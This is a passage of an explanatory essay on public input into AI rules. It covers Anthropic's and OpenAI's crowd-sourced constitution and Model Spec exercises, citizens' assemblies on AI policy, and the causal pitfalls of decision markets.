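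Participants mostly agreed with one another. Huang and colleagues measured how divided the votes on each statement were, on a scale from 0 (everyone on one side) to 1 (an even split). The median was 0.25, which is a split of about 87 to 13 if nobody passes. They take this to suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides.

The agreement looks less impressive once you read the list. Hardly anyone will vote against an AI that is honest, respectful or "as smart as possible". The selection rule also removed the statements that split the two groups, including the pair about the common good and individual liberty. The remaining statements were mostly ones people already agreed on, but a developer needs the most help where people disagree.

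The public's principles do not settle the dose rule. Anthropic's constitution at the time barred the model from offering medical advice but let it discuss general questions about medicine. The public's 75 principles, printed in full in *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, include nothing about medical advice. The final list omits a seed statement against acting as if the AI were giving official medical or legal advice, as well as a participant's proposal that "AI should not give advice", which had little support. A model trained on the list would have to weigh being as helpful as possible against being least likely to cause harm, with no guidance from the public on which matters more. Huang and colleagues say they left such trade-offs to the model and that settling them would need much more human input.

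### What the public's model did differently

The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a grader model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a given principle. The new model learns from many such choices which answers to prefer. Anthropic called the first attempts "annoying". For example, a user who typed "hey" might get an apology for earlier harmful responses. The team fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness. Anthropic doubts that its team could have managed the training without close help from the method's inventors, so few outside groups could have repeated the exercise on their own.

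The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's list put more stress on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid. On standard tests the two models were nearly identical, as these figures from Huang and colleagues show:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
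| General knowledge and language (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, human raters (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, human raters (Elo points) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo points come from the share of head-to-head comparisons each model wins, and a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of them. Huang and colleagues call the gap in harmlessness only just statistically significant. Their table labels the same scores "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, so the safest conclusion is that raters noticed little difference.

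The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers measured it with BBQ, a test whose questions cannot be answered from the text the model is given. In a typical question, the model might read about an old man and a young man in a phone shop and have to say which of them is bad with technology. A model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. The public's model was less biased on all nine social dimensions in the test, especially disability, which fits the public's emphasis on access. Anthropic describes the overall difference as "clear but small".

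The public's model was also more likely to answer factual questions that some people dispute. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But on political opinion surveys, its answers were two to three percentage points less similar than the other model's to those of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to take a side more often, which principles about impartiality would encourage. A model can therefore follow the public's rules without sharing the public's opinions, which is apparently what the public wanted.

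None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. The reduced bias is welcome but is weak evidence that the 1,002 people got the behaviour they voted for. The researchers also trained both models on the same prompts. Anthropic later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts.

### What OpenAI asked, and what it changed

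Two years later OpenAI tried a more concrete approach. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that the company had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people before releasing a new version of its Model Spec in February 2025. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that August of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English, but they could explain their views in their own languages.

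OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people reasonably differ, with four possible answers to each prompt. Participants ranked the answers, gave their reasons, and scored and wrote criteria for judging them, but never saw the Spec itself. This avoids one weakness of the American exercise, since people who all agree that an assistant should be "helpful" may disagree completely once they read four answers to a question about painkillers.

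To check whether these preferences matched the Spec, OpenAI had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random rankings would have agreed half the time, so 80% is a good match but leaves plenty of disagreement. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure also depends on how the model interprets a loosely worded document. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

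OpenAI used two methods to find rule changes that would close these gaps. A reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it improved the match. Separately, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as participants' concern about prompts that hinted at suicide, but reading responses by hand would not scale to much larger surveys. OpenAI then reviewed both sets of proposals internally.

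OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The Spec already allowed general political persuasion as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. The new text clarifies that this permission covers content for a broad audience on any political topic, including a specific politician or party. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes the same change.

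OpenAI did not adopt two popular requests. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual political targeting. A large share also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to allow this eventually, but said doing so responsibly would take more research and product work.

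In January 2026 OpenAI researchers released *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that pairs contested prompts with explicit crowd-sourced criteria, so that a developer can see which answer people preferred and why. The criteria also helped predict rankings that the researchers had held back. In a survey on medicine doses, criteria like these could separate the two kinds of support for the referral rule.

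The Collective Intelligence Project went on to run Global Dialogues, a recurring survey about AI that draws on people from many countries rather than one. Unlike in the experiment with Anthropic, no one trains a model on the answers as part of the survey.

### How Anthropic writes its constitution now

The public's constitution remained an experiment. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for its products.

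In January 2026 Anthropic replaced that constitution with a new one. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) has lead authors who work at Anthropic, and it lists "several Claude models" among its contributors. Anthropic says that it sought feedback from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude, and that it expects to consult specialists in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. The acknowledgements list fifteen outside reviewers, two of whom are Catholic clergy, as Willison (2026) noticed. Anthropic mentions no survey or public vote in its account of how the document was written.

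The new document would also be hard to vote on. Anthropic dropped its list of separate principles because it came to believe that models need to understand the reasons for a rule to apply it sensibly in new situations. Polis works well with a list, since people can accept or reject each line. The new text is an explanation whose passages depend on one another, and Willison puts it at more than 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than a survey participant would read. The public could still judge the behaviour that the document is meant to produce, as OpenAI's participants did.

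### The company still decides

In both exercises the public advised the company, which made the decisions. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that the question of which values AI should embody "requires societal deliberation and collective input".

OpenAI still had the final say over its Spec. It was also less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users and developers cannot override.

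OpenAI explains this caution partly by noting that participants ranked the answers to each prompt in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, such as allowing erotica against keeping children safe. Participants also could not see risks that appear only at scale. Someone who reads a single tailored political message may find it harmless, but the company has to consider what happens if a campaign generates millions of them. Reviewers also asked whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended, and whether a change conflicted with safety policy or with products already in development.

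The point about scale is a good one, but it is a forecast that tailored messages would do harm the participants had not considered. OpenAI could have explained this to them and asked again. If they had changed their minds, the refusal would have matched their wishes. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with participants, so outsiders cannot tell whether it corrected a mistake about consequences or overruled the public's values.

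A company also exercises discretion well before the final review. Anthropic and its partner chose which public to ask, wrote the seed statements, set the criteria for moderation and fixed the cut-off. They published their data and explained these choices, so critics can at least rerun the selection with a different cut-off. But they asked the 1,002 Americans only about a chatbot's behaviour, not about whether Anthropic should release a more powerful model. Huang and colleagues warn that their method does not cover a developer's organisational or governance decisions, and that it could distract from the need for public input on them.

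This weakness comes more from the arrangement with the company than from surveys themselves, since a developer could just as easily ignore an advisory market price. A developer could also commit in advance to adopting every rule above a stated level of consensus unless it publishes a reason for refusing and puts that reason to the participants. Neither company did so in these exercises. Governments can use the same tools with more authority. Taiwan used Polis to consult the public on regulating Uber, and according to Blair and colleagues, the results informed national policy on ride-sharing. A legislature that ran such a survey on medicine doses could write the answer into law, and the developer would have to follow it even if its own reviewers disagreed.

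## The case for citizens' assemblies

In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, notes that each pollster worded the question differently, which may account for some of the gap. A legislator also can't tell from the answers which kinds of AI people had in mind or what they would give up for a slowdown. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, says that polls give only broad indicators of how the public might judge a proposal. Supporters of citizens' assemblies want to know what people would say after studying and debating the question.

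### Why a considered opinion might count for more

One person's answer to a survey almost never changes a policy, so a busy person has little reason to study the subject first. A member of a 100-person assembly has more reason to, because each member has a hundredth of the vote and organisers usually pay members for their time. The same person might therefore give one opinion in a phone survey and a different one after a weekend of work in an assembly.

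James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, uses deliberative polls to measure how deliberation changes people's views. A random sample answers a questionnaire, spends a day or more discussing the subject, and then answers the same questionnaire again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll that brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend in 2019. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from nearly 80% to about 40%. A comparison group answered both questionnaires without attending, and its views changed much less.

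That is good evidence that considered opinions can differ from first ones, but not that the considered ones are better, since people can also change their minds because the group seems to expect it.

The other half of the case is that a lottery draws assembly members from the whole population. Traders and people who answer open consultations choose themselves, and traders with more money can move a price further. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, an essay on the blog Programmable Mutter, traces the underlying idea, that the people who represent us should resemble us, to the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who called it "descriptive representation." Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the non-profit DemocracyNext, says on Denizen's podcast episode *Citizens Assemblies* that lobbyists have less to offer assembly members than they do politicians, because members need no campaign money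 and cannot run for re-election.

Hanson could reply that traders do not need to resemble the public, because they only forecast. Toxicologists do not need to be representative to estimate a lethal dose. So resemblance to the public is a strong reason to let an assembly decide how to weigh an overdose against a delay in care, but a weak reason to let it estimate how many overdoses a rule would cause.

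The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a harder objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). As assembly members learn about an issue, their views move away from those of the wider public, who must then accept conclusions without having heard the reasons for them. She calls this blind deference. Ireland addressed the problem by holding a referendum. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove it. Referendums can work for a few large questions, but no country could hold one on every setting in a chatbot.

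The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy gives too much attention to lotteries and deliberation. It recommends studying enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. An assembly usually disbands after it reports, so if a government ignores the report, there may be no organised group left to complain.

### How an assembly works

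Taiwan used an online assembly in 2024 to decide what to do about deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. Scammers were running advertisements with a fake Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Audrey Tang, then the minister of digital affairs, has described the process in several talks.

The government began by sending 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers, asking what people should do together about the fraud. Thousands volunteered, according to *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, Tang's own website. Organisers then used a stratified lottery, a draw with quotas, to pick 447 people who mirrored Taiwan in occupation, gender and location, as Tang (2025) explains in *Communal AI for a Plural World*. Quotas cannot fully correct for the absence of people who ignored the message.

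Next, assembly members normally hear from experts who disagree with one another. In a deliberative poll, each small group agrees on questions and puts them to a panel with opposing views. Whoever picks the experts has a lot of influence at this stage.

Members talk in small groups, with a facilitator who keeps them on the subject and stops a few people from dominating. The Taiwanese members met in 44 video rooms of about ten, with software as the facilitator. Tang says an idea could leave a room only after its author had persuaded the other nine people. That demanding test probably favours moderate proposals over bold ones.

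Then somebody has to turn many suggestions into a text. In slower assemblies the members draft it themselves over several meetings. In Taiwan a language model called TAIDE combined the proposals from all 44 rooms on the same day. The package had three parts:

- label unsigned advertisements as probable scams;
- make platforms pay for losses from deepfake advertisements that users did not ask for;
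- slow down the services of companies that refuse to comply, until they do.

In the final vote 85% agreed, and Tang says the other 15% could live with the result. Parliament passed the law with support from several parties. According to Tang's figures, impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year.

The law may well have caused most of that fall, although a year of other anti-fraud work and changes by the platforms could have contributed. It is less clear how much credit the assembly deserves. Almost nobody defends scam advertisements, so the members only had to agree on a remedy. The assembly's main contribution may have been to give legislators from rival parties a proposal that came from none of them.

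Most assemblies get a weaker official response. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 assemblies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*. But Youngs (2026) argues in *Europe's Tide of Citizen Assemblies* that deliberation must enter a "radically new phase" to have a more far-reaching impact in Europe. In France, for example, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then rejected some of them, and the government and parliament weakened others.

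### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious proposal for an assembly on AI came out of a dispute about slowing AI progress. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI models to improve more slowly. He promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of continuing access to the company's systems that employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on the US government to back an international slowdown.

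Eleven days later, Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argued that the chief executives cannot stop the race even if they agree. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale. She and Tang describe a race between companies nested within a race between the United States and China. American companies and officials justify the domestic race by pointing to the one with China.

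Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a poor but certain meal. They all prefer the stag and go after a hare only when they stop trusting the others. The stag stands for AI that develops slowly enough to be safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country gets by racing on.

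Some invented numbers show how the game works. Each cell gives the value to one country, depending on what both countries do:

| | The other country slows | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country slows | 10 | 0 |
| This country races | 7 | 4 |

If this country thinks the other will slow with probability *q*, slowing is worth 10*q* on average. Racing is worth 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 + 3*q*. Slowing is better when

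10*q* > 4 + 3*q*, which means *q* > 4/7, or about 57%.

A country that is 50% sure its rival will slow down will race, and one that is 60% sure will slow down too, although both want the same outcome. Cooperation is harder with more parties. With the same payoffs, a company with five rivals needs all five to keep their word. If each does so independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which is barely enough. At 0.8 each, the chance is 33%, which is too low.

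So the players need reasons to trust one another more than they need a world government to force them. Landemore and Tang say this trust requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. They regard the promised evaluators as a start on verification. But the companies bring in those evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to believe the results. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

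*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay Landemore had published the month before, describes what authority a global assembly might have. The United Nations would convene it after a series of local and national assemblies, and it could ratify, amend or replace a draft constitution for AI. No court would enforce the text. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which gives critics a standard to hold them to. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips.

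### Is the race really a stag hunt?

The argument depends on the table's value of 7 for racing alone. Suppose a country thinks racing alone is worth 12, because the winner would dominate the world economy. Then racing beats slowing whatever the other country does (12 against 10, and 4 against 0), and no amount of trust helps. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Landemore and Tang explicitly deny that the race is one.

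President Trump seems to see it differently. He rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Taken literally, that means a lone lead is worth much more than a shared slowdown. The companies' preferences are harder to infer. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts thought no company could credibly slow down alone, because it might lose ground to less cautious rivals, but that would be true in either game.

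Landemore and Tang's best reply is that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. If racing alone would be worth 12 but has a probability *r* of ending in a disaster worth nothing, its average value is 12(1 − *r*), which is below 10 when *r* is greater than one in six. Two governments could therefore want the same things and still disagree about which game they are playing, because one thinks the technology is more dangerous than the other does. An assembly of ordinary people is an odd body to settle this factual disagreement.

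Penalties could also make a slowdown possible. If a country that breaks an agreement loses trade and chips worth 3 points, its payoff from racing alone drops from 12 to 9. But slowing is then worth it only if *q* exceeds 80%. Powerful governments would also have to impose the penalties, because the assembly could not.

Even in a true stag hunt, the assembly may not be the right witness. Its members cannot inspect a data centre, so they would have to trust evaluators, as everyone else does. Both governments would also have to believe that members from the other country could speak freely. An inspectorate staffed by engineers from both countries might reassure them more. There is also little experience to build on, as *Lessons from the Democratic Odyssey* (2026) finds few examples of citizens' assemblies across borders and no permanent ones.

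An assembly is better suited to deciding what the evaluators should check for. How long to delay new medicines for a given reduction in risk is a question of values, and at present the companies answer it when they set their thresholds. The question also has to be answered for many different uses of AI. In *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, Tang (2026) compares AI tools to vehicles that range from bicycles to rockets. Tang considers translation safe and says it should keep accelerating, but says computing power meant for systems that nobody understands should go to safer uses. An assembly could sort other uses of AI in this way. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and judge afterwards whether institutions had acted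 legitimately.

Assemblies are also slow. A recent EU panel took three months to hold three sessions. Landemore accepts that a full global process may take too long, so she would start by having AI models interview hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft within months. People would then correct the draft in live online discussions, and assemblies would follow if there was time. As evidence that the interviews are feasible, she cites a 2025 project in which Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But those people had chosen to use Claude and to answer, so the interviews lacked the lottery that is supposed to give an assembly its authority.

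### Deliberations on AI so far

Meta, which owns Facebook, has sponsored the largest ones. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, on a forum about harassment in virtual reality. Landemore reports that nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part in small online groups. Meta ran forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants discussed how open chatbots should be with users, how to handle cultural sensitivities and how long companies should keep data. In 2025 the Stanford lab announced a joint forum with companies including Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. A joint forum has an advantage over a company's own because a firm that adopts a costly recommendation can hope its competitors will do the same.

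Governments and universities have tried smaller and slower designs. During its presidency of the Council of the EU in 2024, Belgium gathered 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss AI in Europe. In November 2025 a university in Lausanne worked with the University of Geneva to organise an assembly of 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out the members' 20 proposals alongside a survey of 734 residents, so readers can compare what the assembly wanted with what the wider public thought. Readers cannot tell from this how much the discussion changed anyone's mind, which would require asking the same people the same questions before and after it.

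In November 2026, about 150 people from all 27 EU countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026). AI was one of many topics. California is asking residents about AI's effects on work and society through an online platform, Engaged California. Tino Cuéllar, a key figure in the platform's design, has since become Anthropic's head of global affairs, according to Gardels' *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*.

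The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign by a network of non-profits and universities, wants to make such exercises a regular part of international negotiations. It released a white paper in July 2026 and sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance later that month. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies. The campaign had done only preparatory work by then, so it offers no evidence yet about what people conclude.

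These exercises show that ordinary people will spend hours or weekends on AI policy and can produce usable recommendations. They give much less evidence that the recommendations have influence. Landemore, who advised a 2023 OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to design ways of collecting public input, says the programme never led to anything close to what the company's reach could support.

### When discussion makes a group worse

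The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that talking improves judgement. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), he argues that discussion usually leaves a group with a more extreme version of the view it started with. If most members lean towards the referral rule, most of the arguments they hear will favour it. Members also want the others to like them, so they shift towards whatever view seems popular.

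*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which about 60 people in Colorado discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions in small groups. Groups from Boulder, a liberal city, became more liberal, while groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. In both cities, people also came to agree more with the other members of their group.

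Sunstein also worries about shared mistakes, and an old result in probability shows why. Suppose 99 people vote on whether the referral rule would drive patients to worse sources of advice. If each independently has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, that falls to about 16%. In the second case, a larger assembly would do even worse. Discussion can help if somebody in the room knows the answer and says so, but groups tend to discuss what everybody already knows. Partly for this reason, Sunstein saw promise in prediction markets, which reward unusual information.

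Defenders of assemblies reply that the Colorado groups were unlike an assembly because their members already agreed with one another and heard no opposing experts. In the 2019 American poll, which mixed supporters of both parties and gave them balanced briefings, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and disliked each other less. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015), in *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, ran an experiment in Finland that separates the effect of discussion rules from the effect of mixing people with different views. They put some people who were hostile to immigration into like-minded groups, but gave them information, a moderator and rules for discussion. These groups became more accepting of immigration.

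Together these studies are good evidence that a well-run assembly will not drift to extremes. They provide less evidence about whether its members will share the same mistakes. Researchers can measure whether people's views moved closer together, but they would need to know the right answer to tell whether those views moved towards the truth, and nobody knows the right answer for a new AI rule when the assembly meets.

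AI may make good facilitation cheaper. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system shows the group the statement that would win a vote based on those predicted rankings. Members criticise it, and the language model revises it.

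More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms, so the gain did not come simply from repeating the majority's view.

However, the participants never spoke to one another, and the system did not check facts. If a group wrongly believed that referrals were harmless, the system could produce a fair and well-written statement of that false belief. 王 (2026) reports a more active role for AI in *台灣民主基金會舉辦「AI審議」論壇 嘗試以人工智慧代理人擔任桌長*. At a forum in Taipei in November 2026, an AI agent chaired a citizens' group discussing phones in schools. It had to run the meeting fairly and keep track of where people agreed and disagreed.

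A chair of this kind favors some values over others. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or more individualist than those of any society surveyed. Weinberg (2026) adds in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. Landemore suggests having several models debate a draft, so that outsiders can see which positions they adopted and abandoned. But a few companies would still control all the models, so she wants people to debate the result among themselves before anyone treats it as the public's view.

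## Whether market prices show what a rule would cause

A citizens' assembly can ask a pharmacist what would happen if an assistant stopped answering questions about doses. The organisers of a decision market have to infer the answer from a price, which measures something slightly different. If a contract is void unless the developer adopts the referral rule, its price reflects what traders expect to happen *given that* the developer adopts the rule, but the developer needs to know what adopting it would *cause*.

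Statisticians write the expected harm given that a rule is adopted as E[harm | rule], and the expected harm from imposing the rule regardless of circumstances as E[harm | do(rule)]. The two often differ. For example, people who have just seen a doctor are sicker than average, but sending healthy people to the doctor would not make them ill.

### How the developer's knowledge gets into the price

Suppose the model behind the medical assistant is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable about doses, and traders do not know which. After trading ends, the developer will test the model and adopt the answering rule if it is reliable or the referral rule if it is not. The invented figures below give the expected harm score for each rule.

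| | Reliable model | Unreliable model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering rule | 500 | 780 | 640 |
| Referral rule | 560 | 600 | 580 |

Without the test, referral is the better choice, because it causes 580 points of harm on average and answering causes 640. But traders in the answering market get their money back whenever the model turns out to be unreliable, so they can ignore the 780 points of harm that answering would cause in that case, and the price settles at 500. In the referral market, the price settles at 600. A regulator who mistook these prices for the effects of the rules would order every assistant to answer, expecting 500 points of harm, and would get 640 on average.

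The same error can appear when all traders have the same information. In *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, Anders_H imagines a market on the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States if Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush won the next election. Everyone agrees that there are seven equally likely futures. Two of them include an attack, which can happen only if Kim Jong-un stays in power and does not depend on who wins the election. Clinton wins in three futures, one of which includes an attack, so the risk given a Clinton win is 1/3. Bush wins in the other four, one of which includes an attack, so the risk given a Bush win is 1/4. Voters who relied on the prices would choose Bush to reduce a risk that their choice does not affect.

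Traders could bet separately on the case where Kim stays and the case where he falls. But each extra yes-or-no factor doubles the number of cases, so ten factors would require 1,024 markets for each candidate. People would also disagree about which factors to include. Anders_H thinks the only sure solution is for officials to commit in advance to letting the prices alone decide.

Hanson listed this problem as "decision selection bias" among the potential difficulties in *Conditional Markets*, a set of conference slides from 2002. The term refers to the error in conditional prices when information that arrives after trading can still affect the choice. In a later post, *Decision Selection Bias*, he gives an example in which a board knows exactly what a company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only a range of possibilities. In the worst case he could construct,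 prices favoured keeping an executive whom the board should have dismissed, judging by the traders' own information. He then varied how closely the two values were related and found that prices seldom pointed the wrong way. This is somewhat reassuring, but the result comes from a diagram with one simple shape, and nobody knows how well real decisions about AI fit it.

### The two-coin market

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), argued that conditional markets have all the same problems as observational studies in medicine. Few readers were persuaded. In 2025 Dynomight tried again with a thought experiment about two coins, and Bolton Bailey turned it into a real market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, quotes the rules:

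- Coin A is an ordinary coin that lands heads 60% of the time.
- Coin B is a trick coin. It always lands heads with probability 59%, and otherwise it always lands tails.
- Traders learn which kind of coin B is 24 hours before the markets close.
- At the close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price. Contracts on that coin pay 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund.

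Anyone choosing a coin before the reveal should take A, since 60% is higher than 59%. But contracts on B are worth more than 0.59, because the buyer will often get a refund if B is a tails coin. Let *b* be the price of a B contract, and *q* the chance that the organiser cancels B's market if B is a tails coin. Assume that if B is a heads coin, its price will end higher than A's.

| Coin B | Chance | What happens | Buyer's gain |
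|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 0.59 | The organiser flips B | 1 − *b* |
| Always tails, market cancelled | 0.41*q* | The buyer gets a refund | 0 |
| Always tails, market not cancelled | 0.41(1 − *q*) | The organiser flips B | −*b* |

The expected profit is 0.59(1 − *b*) − 0.41(1 − *q*)*b*. Setting it to zero gives the break-even price:

*b* = 0.59 ÷ (1 − 0.41*q*)

If the organiser never cancelled, *q* would be 0 and the price would be 0.59. If *q* is 0.5, the price is 0.59 ÷ 0.795, or 0.742. A *q* of just over 4% is enough to push B above A.

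Traders on Manifold bid coin B up to 0.90. By the formula, this implies a *q* of about 0.84, meaning they saw a 16% chance that B's price would stay above A's even after everyone knew B was a tails coin. That is believable on Manifold, where someone may keep a price wrong for fun. B turned out to always land heads, so people who had bought at 0.90 made a profit, but the price had still been far above the known 59% chance of heads.

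The early prices were misleading, but the market's way of choosing a coin worked well. If B had been a tails coin, traders would very probably have sold it and the organiser would have flipped A. With perfect traders, the chance of heads would be 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84%, much higher than if either coin had been chosen in advance. Dynomight accepted that prices reflected causation by the time the market closed.

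### News between the price and the decision

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson recommends leaving no time for news to arrive between the market price and the decision. He says the market should make the decision directly, or the people who make it should trade and so reveal what they know. Organisers should also announce when the decision will come, measure prices over a short period, and pay traders more for information just before that period begins.

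Dynomight answered with a version in which nobody knows when the decision will come. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1, the organiser immediately closes the markets and flips the coin with the higher price. On a 2, they reveal what kind of coin B is. Any other number changes nothing. The reveal is as likely to come first as the close, so *q* is 0.5 and B trades at about 0.742, against 0.60 for A. If the close comes first, the organiser flips B, the worse coin.

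In this example the organiser loses only one percentage point by making the mistake, but the loss could be larger. If B had only a 43% chance of being a heads coin, the same daily draw would put its price at about 0.601, still just above A's, and the organiser would lose 17 percentage points.

Hanson agrees that both versions produce badly biased prices and that following them naively would be a mistake. He says the fault in both is that somebody decides using news that arrived after traders set the price. His response is "Don't do that." If the time of the decision is uncertain, he would open a new market just before each moment when a decision is possible, with three options: coin A, coin B, or wait. Bets on "coin B now" would then stand only if the organiser flipped B using only what traders already knew, so their price would be 0.59. Waiting would be worth about 0.72, assuming the organiser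 still had to choose on a random day. That day would be equally likely to come before the reveal, when the organiser would flip A with a 60% chance of heads, or after it, when the chance would be 84%.

This answers the coin example, but it requires many more markets, each of which needs traders. It is a less complete answer to an argument in Dynomight's 2022 post, in which the news comes from other traders. Suppose a developer will try a rule only if its price ends above 25. The price is 30, and a trader thinks the rule is worth 20. If the trader is right, other people will probably work it out too, the price will fall below 25 and the trader's bet will be void. If the trader is wrong, the price will stay up and the bet will lose. Sceptics therefore have little reason to trade, and without them the price drifts upwards. A sharp deadline reduces the problem, because in the last few minutes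 traders have little left to learn from each other's bids, but it also gives informed people a reason to wait until then to trade.

A government or company that uses a decision market only for advice creates the gap Hanson warns about if its officials decide weeks after seeing the prices, using information that traders never had. Advisory markets may therefore be a less cautious way to start than they seem. An AI developer constantly receives test results and incident reports, so it would get more reliable prices by letting the market choose one small setting on a fixed date than by using prices as advice on an important rule and deliberating for a month.

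### Rasmont's bronze bull

Rasmont argued in January 2026 that putting the market in charge would not remove the bias, because traders could create it themselves. In Rasmont's example, somebody proposes an enormous bronze bull for Times Square as a monument to prosperity. It would cost half a billion dollars and do slightly more harm than good. But traders believe that a country approves such monuments only when its economy is strong, so they treat approval as good news about the economy.

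Suppose, for illustration, that national welfare will be 70 in good times and 50 in bad, with equal probability, and that building the statue lowers it by one point. The market approves the statue 80% of the time if good times are coming and 20% of the time if bad times are. Expected welfare is then 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 − 1 = 65 given approval and 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54 given rejection. Expected welfare is 11 points higher given approval, even though building the statue regardless of the economy would give 59 and never building it would give 60.

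The same reasoning can block a useful policy. An economic rescue package might fail because approving it would signal a crisis. A strict rule on medical answers could fail if traders took its adoption as a sign that somebody knew of a wave of overdoses. Rasmont calls futarchy "parasitic" because traders profit from using these decisions to bet on the state of the economy, while the public suffers from the bad policies that result.

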